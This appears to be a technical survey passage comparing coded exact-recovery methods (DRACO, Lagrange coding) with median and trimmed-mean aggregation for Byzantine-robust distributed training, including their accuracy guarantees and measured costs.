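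Suppose the workers have to multiply two blocks of data, X₁ and X₂, by the parameters w, and the correct results are 5 and 8. The server gives four workers the blocks X₁, X₂, X₁ + X₂ and X₁ + 2X₂, one each. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the correct answers are 5, 8, 13 and 21. If worker 2 sends 100 instead of 8, the other three answers are still consistent with results of 5 and 8. No other pair of results matches three of the four answers, so the server recovers 5 and 8.

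This takes four block multiplications, whereas three copies of each block would take six. The 2s + 1 bound still holds because each block affects three of the four answers. The total is lower because a worker with a mixture of two blocks does only one block's worth of work.

Data, Song and Diggavi (2019), in *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization*, apply this to generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the example's features. The gradient is Xᵀφ′(Xw), where X is the whole data table, Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and φ′ is a simple function that acts on one number per example. The server encodes the data once, before training, and each step then has two rounds:

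1. The workers multiply their encoded data by w. The server corrects the errors, recovers Xw and applies φ′.
2. The workers multiply their encoded data for Xᵀ by the result. The server corrects the errors again and recovers the gradient.

The encoded data take up 2P/(P − 2s) times as much space as the original. With 500 workers, 50 of them corrupt, that is 2.5 times, while DRACO would need 101 copies of every gradient. The method tolerates any corrupt minority, however the data are distributed. When up to a third of the workers are corrupt, its storage, computation and communication stay within a constant factor of those of unprotected training, regardless of cluster size. But the initial encoding takes about 1 + 2s times as much work as handing out the data unencoded.

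*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea from multiplication to any polynomial. Suppose the server wants the squares of 2 and 3, and one worker may be corrupt. The server draws a straight line through the two inputs, u(z) = 2 + z, so that u(0) = 2 and u(1) = 3. Five workers receive the values of u at z = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and square them. The correct answers are 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, which all lie on the parabola (2 + z)². If one answer is wrong, the other four still determine the parabola, and the server reads the two squares from it at z = 0 and z = 1. Three copies of each computation would take six workers.

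With K blocks of data, the inputs lie on a curve of degree K − 1, and f multiplies that degree by its own. If no worker is slow and the data need not be hidden from the workers, the method requires

P ≥ (K − 1) × deg f + 2s + 1

workers. Tolerating another corrupt worker takes only two more workers, regardless of K. With repetition it takes two more copies of all K computations. For 100 blocks, a polynomial of degree 2 and s = 5, Lagrange coding needs 209 workers where repetition needs 1,100. The speed tests by Yu and colleagues used linear regression, whose gradient is a polynomial of low degree, and the difficulty they tested was slow workers rather than corrupt ones.

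### Why deep networks don't fit

Both methods need a computation whose output for a mixture of inputs can be predicted from its outputs for the separate inputs, and a deep network doesn't have this property. For example, many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying ReLU to 3 and −3 separately and adding the results gives 3, but applying it to the sum of 3 and −3 gives 0. If an honest worker received a mixture of training examples, it would compute the gradient for the mixture, and the server couldn't convert this into the gradients for the original examples.

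The matrix multiplications inside each layer are still linear, so the server could in principle protect them one at a time. But it would have to collect and correct the results before every ReLU, then encode the inputs for the next layer again at every training step. The method of Data and colleagues needs two rounds per step for a model with a single multiplication by w. A network with dozens of layers would need dozens of rounds, and the time spent waiting would cancel most of the benefit of distributing the work.

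Replacing ReLU with a polynomial doesn't make Lagrange coding practical either, because the degrees of successive layers multiply. If each of ten layers squares its values, the network's output has degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the gradient's degree is higher still. For 100 blocks and s = 5, computing the output alone would require 101,387 workers, almost a hundred times as many as repetition. *Generalized Lagrange Coded Computing* (2022) offers a more flexible trade-off between computation and communication, but it is still for polynomials of limited degree. When the degree is too high for the number of workers, Yu and colleagues switch to a variant that, without the privacy requirement, is repetition with 2s + 1 copies of every computation.

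## Median and trimmed-mean aggregation

Statistical aggregation does not need DRACO's 2s + 1 copies of every gradient, but it gives the server only an estimate, whose accuracy depends on the statistic that replaces the average.

### The rules and their costs

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the P values it has received for each of the d parameters and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if P is even. To compute the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed share β of the sorted values from each end and averages the rest. Both rules treat each parameter separately, so the server may drop a worker's value for one parameter and keep that worker's value for another.

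The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. It has no direct formula, so the server starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the gradients, weighting each gradient by 1 divided by its distance from the current guess. With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

With more parameters, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can differ a lot. Suppose three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average and the geometric median are both 1/3 for every parameter, but the coordinate-wise median is 0 for every parameter, so the model doesn't change. Something similar can happen in a language model, where the parameters that represent a rare word often get a gradient of zero from workers whose examples don't contain it. If fewer than half the workers have examples with the word,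 the coordinate-wise median doesn't change those parameters.

Krum and Bulyan are two other rules that come up often. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the one gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its P − s − 2 nearest neighbours. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes Bulyan as using Krum repeatedly to select P − 2s gradients and then taking their trimmed mean.

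Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare what most of these rules cost the server:

| Rule | Server's work grows with | Corrupt workers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Average | P × d | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | P × d | fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | P log P × d | up to the number dropped at each end, and fewer than half |
| Geometric median | P × d for each round of averaging | fewer than half |
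| Krum | P² × d | s ≤ (P − 3)/2 |
| Bulyan | at least P² × d | s ≤ (P − 3)/4 |

No aggregation rule can withstand corruption of half the workers, because the corrupt workers could then act exactly like honest workers with different data. Exact recovery has the same limit but needs much more computation to get close to it. With 24 of 50 workers corrupt, it needs 49 copies of each gradient, while the median needs only one.

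### The six workers again

In the earlier example, the true gradients are 2, 3, 7, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 3. The trimmed mean here drops the smallest and largest values.

| Worker 1 sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −900 | −147.3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 900 | 152.7 | 3 | 3.75 |

The median stays between 2.5 and 3, and the trimmed mean between 2.25 and 3.75, whatever worker 1 sends. The error is therefore bounded but seldom zero. The median is 2.5 even when no worker is corrupt, because it gives no extra weight to worker 3's unusually large gradient.

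The server also doesn't find out which worker was corrupt. When worker 1 sends −900, the trimmed mean drops both that false value and the correct value 7. When worker 1 sends 1, its false value is identical to worker 4's correct one.

The protection fails abruptly once there are too many corrupt workers. If workers 1 and 2 both send −900, the trimmed mean drops only one of the two values and is −223.5. The median is still a harmless 1.5, but it falls to −449.5 if worker 3 also sends −900.

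### The part of the error that more workers can't remove

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how large the error is in general. In their setting, each of P workers holds n data samples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and a share α of the workers is corrupt. For a strongly convex loss (shaped like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere), the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is of the order

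α/√n + 1/√(nP) for the trimmed mean

α/√n + 1/√(nP) + 1/n for the median

apart from constants and logarithms. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove something weaker, which is that at some step the true gradient becomes about this small.

The 1/√(nP) term is the ordinary sampling error of nP examples, present even without corruption. The 1/n term arises because the median of skewed data differs from the mean. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example of a distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26. Collecting more values doesn't close that gap, but averaging n samples on each worker before taking the median narrows it, because averages are less skewed than single samples.

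Median aggregation can limit accuracy even when no worker is corrupt. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on images of handwritten digits, half of which showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. They used 16 workers, all honest, and each processed one image per step. Accuracy with the median, the geometric median and Krum never exceeded 75%, the combined share of the two most common digits, but the trimmed mean had no such ceiling.

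The corrupt workers cause the α/√n term. Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution, and 10% of the workers are corrupt and all send very low values to pull the median down as far as possible. The median is then an honest value with about 44% of the honest values below it, 0.14 standard deviations below the honest mean. Increasing the number of workers from 50 to 5,000 reduces the median's random error from about 0.19 standard deviations to about 0.02, but doesn't change this shift. Each honest value averages n samples, so the standard deviation, and therefore the shift, is proportional to 1/√n.

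Yin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an error of at least this order, so a cleverer statistic can't reduce the order. If the true mean moves by a small fraction of a standard deviation, the old and new bell curves overlap almost completely, and the corrupt workers can send exactly the values that make up the difference. The server then receives the same mixture of values in both cases and can't tell which mean is the true one. The argument for 2s + 1 copies is similar, but relies on tied votes instead of overlapping curves.

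When a server splits a mini-batch of fixed size B among P workers, each worker gets n = B/P examples, so the first term in these rates becomes α√(P/B), which grows as workers join. With 10,000 examples and 10% of workers corrupt, this term is about 0.003 for 10 workers and 0.03 for 1,000.

The median requires gradients with limited variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean requires extreme values to become exponentially rare. The trimmed mean also requires the server to choose β at least as large as α, which the server may not know. Choosing a much larger β to be safe weakens the guarantee.

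The short formulas omit the number of parameters, d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) includes it, and the α term then grows with √d for the median and with d for the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that if the only assumption is bounded variance in every direction, both rules have error of order √(αd), while the best estimators reach √α. But Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the known robust estimators for high dimensions tend to take time proportional to d² per step. For a model with a billion parameters, that would be about 10¹⁸ operations per step, which favours the median and trimmed mean.

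The median and trimmed mean do well against moderate corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to recognise digits on 40 workers, two of which used wrong labels (9 for 0, 8 for 1 and so on). The wrong labels cut accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% with averaging, but accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

Corrupt workers with wrong labels don't coordinate to do as much damage as possible, but attackers can. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that if corrupt workers all shift their values in the same direction, but stay within the normal variation among honest workers, the server has no outliers to drop. With 20% of the workers corrupt, this attack cut a model's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

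*Fall of Empires* (2019) explains that a limit on the error of the server's gradient estimate doesn't prevent updates in the wrong direction. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.3 of it, the estimate may still be −0.2, which moves the parameter the wrong way. The danger grows during training because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a solution, while the noise in the mini-batches remains.

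A small bias also adds up over many steps. Suppose corrupt workers shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations at every step, as in the bell-curve example. After 100 steps, the shifts total 14 standard deviations, while the random errors in one honest worker's gradients partly cancel and typically total only 10. After 10,000 steps, the totals are 1,400 and 100.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule that uses only the current step's gradients has this weakness. For any such rule, there are simple loss functions on which the error never falls below a level proportional to α times the gradient variance, however long training lasts. The result applies to both medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

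### Worker momentum

The arithmetic of accumulation also suggests a repair. If honest noise cancels over time and a deliberate bias doesn't, the server should look at averages over time. In worker momentum, each worker sends a running average instead of its latest gradient, for example

new message = 0.9 × previous message + 0.1 × new gradient

This roughly averages the last ten gradients and cuts the variance of the honest messages at least tenfold. Corrupt workers must then either bias their messages less or stand out from the honest ones.

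Combined with a sufficiently accurate aggregation rule, worker momentum removes the lasting error when all workers draw from the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that after T steps the average squared gradient is of the order

√(σ²/T × (1/P + α))

where σ² is the variance of a worker's gradients. Corruption still slows the training, but this goes to zero as T grows. Their proof uses a rule called centred clipping, in which the server starts from the previous step's result and shortens the pull of any message that lies further away than a set radius. It covers up to 10% corrupt workers. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which five were corrupt in most attacks and 11 in one, momentum generally improved the other rules too.

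Hofmeister and colleagues' claim that momentum is in general incompatible with approximate recovery is therefore too broad. It matters where the averaging happens, and here the workers do it before the server aggregates anything.

Unlike DRACO's guarantee, this one requires the same workers to be corrupt throughout. If a different set can be corrupt at each step, a worker's past messages give no information about its next one, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm can then avoid the lasting error.

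### When honest workers disagree

Momentum averages out noise but not permanent differences between the workers' data. Suppose only worker 3 has examples of some rare kind, so its gradient is large at every step. The running average of its gradients will be large too, and the median will keep giving it too little weight.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), a second paper by the same group, measured the effect by giving each worker images of only some digits. One test had no corrupt workers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, all digits were equally common, but five of the 25 workers were corrupt and copied an honest worker, which gave that worker's data too much weight. No filter can detect these corrupt workers, because every message they send matches one from an honest worker.

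| Rule | Accuracy, none corrupt | Same, with bucketing | Accuracy, 20% copying | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without bucketing, which is explained below, plain averaging beat both medians and Krum in both tests. This shows how much worse these rules can perform than averaging when the honest workers differ, but averaging is still unsafe because a single value of −900 would ruin the result.

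Some of the damage from corrupt workers is unavoidable. Let G² be the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean, with each gradient computed on all of that worker's data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are cases in which the squared gradient never falls below the order of αG². The server can't tell whether an unusual message comes from a corrupt worker or from an honest one with unusual data, and more computation doesn't help.

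There are two ways around this limit. The first is to use a model large enough to fit every worker's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same solution, so their disagreement disappears during training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach a true solution if α isn't too large for the amount of disagreement. The second is for a server that holds all the data to shuffle them before handing them out, so that honest gradients differ only by sampling noise.

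The problem is therefore most serious in federated learning, where the data stay with their owners, for example on people's phones. It also arises when a server divides its own data by origin. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of data from different geographic regions, and notes that robust rules alone then leave an error that doesn't vanish.

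### A common measure of robustness

Papers used to define robustness in different ways, which made the rules hard to compare. Allouah and colleagues proposed a single measure, called κ-robustness, that Li, Allouah and colleagues still use in 2026. Let x̄ be the average of the honest gradients. A rule F is κ-robust against s corrupt workers if

‖F(x₁, …, x_P) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest workers)

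for all possible gradients and every choice of P − s workers as the honest ones. The squared error can thus be at most κ times the honest variance.

In the six-worker example, workers 2 to 6 send 3, 7, 1, 2 and 3, which have a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 4.16. The target is 3.2 because worker 1's examples are lost. Exact recovery would include them and give 3. When worker 1 sends −900, the trimmed mean is 2.25, and its squared error is about 0.9, or 0.22 times the variance. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives an exact guarantee for the trimmed mean, which limits the squared error to κ = 1.875 times the variance when one worker out of six is corrupt. Before squaring, the error this allows is about three times the actual one.

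Up to constant factors, Allouah and colleagues found these values, with q = s/(P − 2s):

| Rule | κ | 1 of 100 corrupt | 25 of 100 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | q | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | q(1 + q) | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Krum | 1 + q | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| Either median | (1 + q)² | 1.02 | 2.25 |

For the trimmed mean, κ falls to zero as the number of corrupt workers falls to zero, because a trimmed mean that drops nothing is the average. For the other rules, κ stays near 1, which is consistent with the six honest workers' median of 2.5.

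If workers compute full gradients, this measure implies that the squared gradient norm after many steps is at most 4κG². As long as the corrupt share stays clearly below one half, the trimmed mean gives a bound of order αG², which is the best order any algorithm can guarantee.

*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) uses a different definition, which limits the error by the largest deviation among honest workers instead of the average one. In the example, worker 3's gradient of 7 raises that limit to 14.44 times a constant, so a single unusual worker can weaken the guarantee for everyone.

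### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The error depends on how much honest gradients differ, so the server can reduce it by making them more alike before it applies a rule. Bucketing does this by randomly dividing the gradients into small groups and averaging each group. In the six-worker example with groups of two, the server might pair workers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. If worker 1 sends −900, the group averages are −448.5, 4 and 2.5, and their median is 2.5.

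Groups of two halve the variance, but one corrupt worker corrupts its whole group. The share of corrupt groups can therefore be double the share of corrupt workers, which here means one in three instead of one in six. The median then withstands corruption in only about a quarter of the workers. The table above shows that groups of two still helped considerably.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, the server replaces each gradient with the average of the P − s gradients nearest to it, including itself, and then applies an aggregation rule to these averages. The mixing involves no random draw. If worker 1 sends −900, every honest gradient becomes 3.2 and worker 1's becomes −178.2. The median and the trimmed mean are then both 3.2, which equals the average of the original honest gradients.

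Mixing doesn't always help. If worker 1 sends the plausible value 1, worker 3's honest 7 becomes the outlier. Mixing then replaces each of the other five values with 2, so the median is 2. Without mixing, the median is 2.5, which is closer to the honest workers' mean of 3.2.

What mixing improves is the worst-case guarantee, at least when few workers are corrupt. The new κ is at most

8s/(P − s) × (κ + 1)

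so for a rule with a fixed κ it falls roughly in proportion to the corrupt share. This brings the medians and Krum to the best possible order. The server's work grows with P² × d, as for Krum.

Allouah and colleagues tested both repairs on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them corrupt, and very uneven data. The workers also used momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks:

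| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing clearly improved accuracy, but even its best result was 19 points below the 98.0% reached without corruption, and these figures are the highest accuracies at any point in training. The theory doesn't explain the gain. With four of 17 workers corrupt, 8s/(P − s) is about 2.5, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement over using the rule alone. The trimmed mean's guarantee already had the best possible order, yet its accuracy was poor without mixing and rose by over 50 points with it.

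### Recent results and larger models

Research since then has mostly refined these rules or extended them to new settings. For one family of regression models, *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) adjusts the workers' messages for differences in their data before trimming them. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), the median and the trimmed mean gave similar results with 10% or 20% of workers corrupt. Both remained stable, but corruption widened the gap between them and a model trained on all the data in one place.

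*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that when workers come and go, the protection from median and trimmed-mean aggregation depends on the corrupt share of the workers active in a given round, rather than of all workers. If 20 of 100 workers are corrupt and the server picks ten at random each round, at least half of the ten will be corrupt in about one round in 40.

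There is much less evidence about large models. The experiments above used regression models or fairly small image networks. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) includes a small language task, predicting Shakespeare's text character by character. Its guarantee for the coordinate-wise median also gets worse in proportion to √d. Allouah and colleagues' κ doesn't depend on d, but the two papers measure error differently, and κ multiplies the honest variance, which usually grows with model size.

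Results on images may not carry over to language models. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise roughly follows a bell curve. They advise caution with language tasks, where extreme gradients are more common and carry information that a median discards. The 72-billion-parameter open run described earlier used a median to limit the size of participants' updates, but not to combine them.

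## What exact recovery costs, and how it fared against the geometric median

Redundancy multiplies the gradient computation by r, so it slows training more when that computation takes up a larger share of each step.

### Adding up one step

If the parts of a training step don't overlap, it takes

statistical aggregation: computation + communication + server time

redundancy: r × computation + encoding + communication + server time

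Here "computation" means the time a worker needs for its share of the mini-batch without redundancy. Communication should be the same in both cases, because DRACO doesn't lengthen the messages, and encoding takes almost no time in the repetition code. Redundancy is therefore faster when

(r − 1) × computation < server time saved

Suppose a worker computes for 2 s without redundancy, and r = 11. Redundancy then adds 20 s, so the step gets shorter only if the server saves more than 20 s. If the statistical rule takes only 5 s, redundancy makes the step longer, however fast its decoder is.

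Real systems overlap some of these parts. *Garfield* (2020), a software library for robust training, has a version that starts aggregating some layers of a model while others are still in transit. If the network connection is the bottleneck, a system could also do some of the extra computation during communication. The formula is still a good first estimate, and it fits the DRACO measurements, which list the parts separately.

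### DRACO on 45 machines

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 on rented Amazon EC2 computers, using one server and 45 workers, all without graphics cards. At every step, they picked one, three or five workers at random to be corrupt. A corrupt worker sends its true gradient multiplied by −100 in the reversed-gradient attack, and −100 for every parameter in the constant attack.

The largest network was ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The mini-batch had 180 images from CIFAR-10, or four per worker. These are the average times per step, in seconds, with five corrupt workers and the constant attack:

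| Method | Computation | Communication | Encoding | Server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (unprotected) | 1.64 | 27.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.72 | 39.74 | 0 | 212.31 | 253.8 |
| Repetition code | 20.81 | 39.36 | 0.24 | 7.74 | 68.2 |
| Cyclic code | 23.08 | 39.36 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 75.0 |

The totals are sums of the measured parts. Exact recovery with five corrupt workers requires r = 11, and computation time rose almost 13-fold. Compared with the geometric median, the repetition code added about 19 s of computation but saved over 204 s on the server.

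The repetition code took 2.3 times as long as unprotected averaging, but redundancy accounts for only part of the extra time. Communication took about 39 s with either defence and 28 s with averaging, although the workers send equally long vectors in all three cases. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report exactly the same communication time for both codes in every test, which suggests they measured it once and used it for both.

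The totals for the other two networks, both older image classifiers, show the same ranking:

| Network | Attack | Average | Geometric median | Repetition code | Cyclic code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | constant | 30 s | 254 s | 68 s | 75 s |
| ResNet-152 | reversed | 38 s | 207 s | 71 s | 79 s |
| VGG-19 | constant | 7 s | 87 s | 19 s | 24 s |
| VGG-19 | reversed | 7 s | 54 s | 20 s | 25 s |
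| AlexNet | constant | 26 s | 303 s | 46 s | 60 s |
| AlexNet | reversed | 27 s | 192 s | 47 s | 62 s |

The cyclic code was slower than the repetition code mainly because its workers spent 4 to 14 s per step on encoding.

Chen and colleagues also trained smaller networks for 10,000 steps and compared how long DRACO and the geometric median took to reach the same accuracy. The table shows how many times faster DRACO was under the reversed-gradient attack, with the repetition code first and the cyclic code second:

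| Task | Accuracy | 1 corrupt | 3 corrupt | 5 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 3.2 / 2.9 | 4.5 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 4.2 / 3.3 | 4.3 / 3.4 | 5.5 / 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | median never got there | median never got there | median never got there |
| Movie reviews | 98.5% | 12 / 9 | 19 / 13 | 19 / 12 |

The largest speed-up in these tests is 19-fold, and most are between 2-fold and 6-fold, although the abstract of the DRACO paper describes the method as up to "orders of magnitude" faster. The movie-review figures, which the paper calls test accuracies, are probably accuracies on the training data, since this type of network normally classifies only about three in four unseen reviews correctly.

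### A slow rule on a slow network

The geometric median is easy to beat on speed. In the ResNet-152 test, the server spent 27 times as long on it as on the majority vote. *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent* (Acharya, 2022) called it computationally infeasible for training models with many parameters, and sped it up by applying it to only a block of the parameters at a time. Chen and colleagues also compare DRACO's operation count with Krum's but give no timings for Krum.

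The experiments included neither the coordinate-wise median nor the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed in a paper from the same month. Under the constant attack, any rule that took the server less than about 27 s for ResNet-152, 5.6 s for VGG-19 or 15 s for AlexNet would have had shorter steps than the repetition code. The coordinate-wise median might well have been that fast, but operation counts can't settle it, because averaging and the majority vote both take work proportional to P × d, yet averaging took 0.09 s and the majority vote took 7.74 s.

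The network connection matters even more. Communication took up 94% of an unprotected ResNet-152 step and computation less than 6%, so multiplying the computation by 11 had a limited effect on the total time. It is doubtful whether such a small mini-batch was worth distributing. For ResNet-152, a worker needed 1.64 s for its four images, so one machine would have needed roughly 74 s for all 180, compared with 68 s for the repetition code with 45 workers. For VGG-19, one machine would have needed about 11 s, against 19 s for the repetition code. For AlexNet, it would have needed about 16 s, less than even the 26 s of unprotected distributed training.

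These estimates assume that computation time grows in proportion to the number of images. The measurements support this, since workers with about 11 times as many images took 10 to 13 times as long in the repetition-code runs under the constant attack. Under the threat model, the server is trustworthy and has all the data, so it could have computed the correct gradient by itself.

Chen and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, on 15 workers and raised the number of corrupt workers from one to seven. The time to reach 70% accuracy hardly changed, which they attributed to long communication times. But seven corrupt workers require r = 15, so each worker computes the whole mini-batch. Computation must have taken too little time to matter, so the result is little evidence of how much redundancy slows training when computation takes longer. The long communication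 times also partly explain why *Solon*, which shortens the messages, was so much faster than DRACO.

The speed tests may have favoured DRACO, but the attacks were easy for the geometric median to resist, because a gradient multiplied by −100 and a vector with −100 in every position are both obvious outliers. *Solon* reports that carefully designed attacks broke Bulyan and Signum (a method in which workers send only the sign of each gradient entry) but not its own redundant scheme. With such attacks, DRACO's advantage in accuracy would probably have been larger.

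### AggregaThor's comparison

A year later, in *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) tested DRACO against their own system and got the opposite ranking. AggregaThor adds robust aggregation rules to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The tests used one server and 19 workers, again without graphics cards, to train a small image network with 1.75 million parameters. Both systems were set up to tolerate up to four corrupt workers, but this part of the evaluation measured training without an attack.

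DRACO processed at most a tenth as many batches per second as the TensorFlow systems and took longer to reach the same final accuracy. With Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients that Krum ranks best, AggregaThor took 19% longer than ordinary TensorFlow to reach half the final accuracy. With Bulyan, it took 43% longer.

Damaskinos and colleagues attribute DRACO's slowness mainly to the 2s + 1 copies of every gradient. This is hard to believe, because they also found that DRACO's throughput was about the same whether they set it up for one corrupt worker or four, although it computes each gradient 3 times in the first case and 9 times in the second. If the extra gradients were the main cause, the second setting should have been much slower. DRACO ran on a different library, PyTorch, and that or the way its code used the network may account for much of the gap, so the factor of ten is better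 evidence of a difference in software than of a difference between the defences.

In AggregaThor, aggregation took 35% of the running time with a median rule, 27% with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. Tolerating four corrupt workers by exact recovery would add eight times the original computation. Even if decoding took no time, exact recovery would be faster than the median only if computation took less than 35% / 8, or about 4%, of the median's step. Against Bulyan the limit is 6.5%. Computation might stay under these limits on a very slow network, but hardly anyone would design a cluster that way.

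The AggregaThor tests also suggest why the geometric median never reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the DRACO experiments. In the AggregaThor tests, the median needed no more steps than averaging when each worker had 250 images. With 20 images per worker, it never reached the same accuracy, although no worker was corrupt. Workers in the DRACO experiments had only four images each. Medians are biased with so few examples, and this bias may have reduced the geometric median's accuracy more than the attack did, especially in the runs with only one corrupt worker out of 45.

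### When computation dominates

If everything except computation stays the same, redundancy makes a step longer by the factor

1 + (r − 1) × share of the step spent on computation

| Share of computation | r = 3 | r = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (unprotected ResNet-152, as above) | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 10 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it is closer to what operators of expensive hardware aim for, since they waste money when processors wait for the network. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors. If 90% of that time was gradient computation, computing three copies of every gradient would have stretched the run to about 151 days, and eleven copies to about 540. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting almost a hundred extra days to prevent the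 six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption, though redundancy would also have caught wrong gradients that nobody noticed.

Timings of exact recovery on current accelerators are hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a set of measurements in *Garfield* from 2020. On two GeForce 1080 Ti graphics cards, averaging up to about 15 gradients of ten million numbers each took around 8 ms. The coordinate-wise median took nearly as long. The usual selection algorithms for finding a median branch too often to run well on graphics cards, but Garfield's version sorts values in groups of three using only arithmetic.

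Because the median is this fast, redundancy can save almost no time. If the median takes 8 ms in total, computing three copies of each gradient is faster only when a worker computes its gradient in less than 4 ms, and computing eleven copies only when it takes less than 0.8 ms. A worker would rarely be that fast with a network of ten million parameters and a mini-batch of useful size. Newer accelerators speed up both the median and the gradient computation, so they are unlikely to make redundancy faster. In the timing breakdown for a larger network, ResNet-50, on ordinary processors, computation took about 1.6 s per step. In *Garfield*'s tests, communication made up at least three quarters of the overhead and aggregation less than 11%.

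Exact recovery is no faster than a fast statistical rule, so its extra computation is worthwhile only if it produces better gradients.

### The same computation spent on more examples

Extra computation could also improve the gradients directly, by covering more examples. Suppose 45 workers can each compute gradients for 32 examples per step, and five of the workers are corrupt. The trimmed mean can use 1,440 different examples per step. Exact recovery with s corrupt workers needs 2s + 1 copies of each gradient, which is 11 here, so the same work covers only about 131 examples.

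The errors are easiest to compare for one parameter, in units of the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. The average of N examples has a sampling noise of 1/√N, so for exact recovery the error is

√(11/1,440) ≈ 0.087

For the trimmed mean, the rate of Yin and colleagues, with α = 5/45 and n = 32, gives

α/√n + 1/√(nP) ≈ 0.020 + 0.026 = 0.046

if one ignores the constants. At equal computation, the trimmed mean has about half the error.

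The result doesn't depend on n. Multiplying both errors by √(nP) turns exact recovery's into √(2s + 1) and the trimmed mean's into 1 + s/√P:

| Corrupt workers out of 45 | Exact recovery | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 22 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

The trimmed mean's figure is smaller for every number of corrupt workers that exact recovery can tolerate.

Unknown constants could easily account for a factor of two, so a specific case helps. Suppose the honest workers' values follow a bell curve and the five corrupt workers send extremely low values. The server drops the five lowest and five highest values, which removes the corrupt values but also the five highest honest ones. The remaining 35 values are too low by about 0.042 on average, with a random error of about 0.029. The typical combined error is 0.050, still well below 0.087. No other corrupt values could push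 this trimmed mean lower.

The trimmed mean's advantage is smaller if honest gradients often take extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* gives a rate with √α in place of α when only bounded variance is assumed. Making that change in the formula raises the trimmed mean's error from 0.046 to about 0.085, practically the same as exact recovery's.

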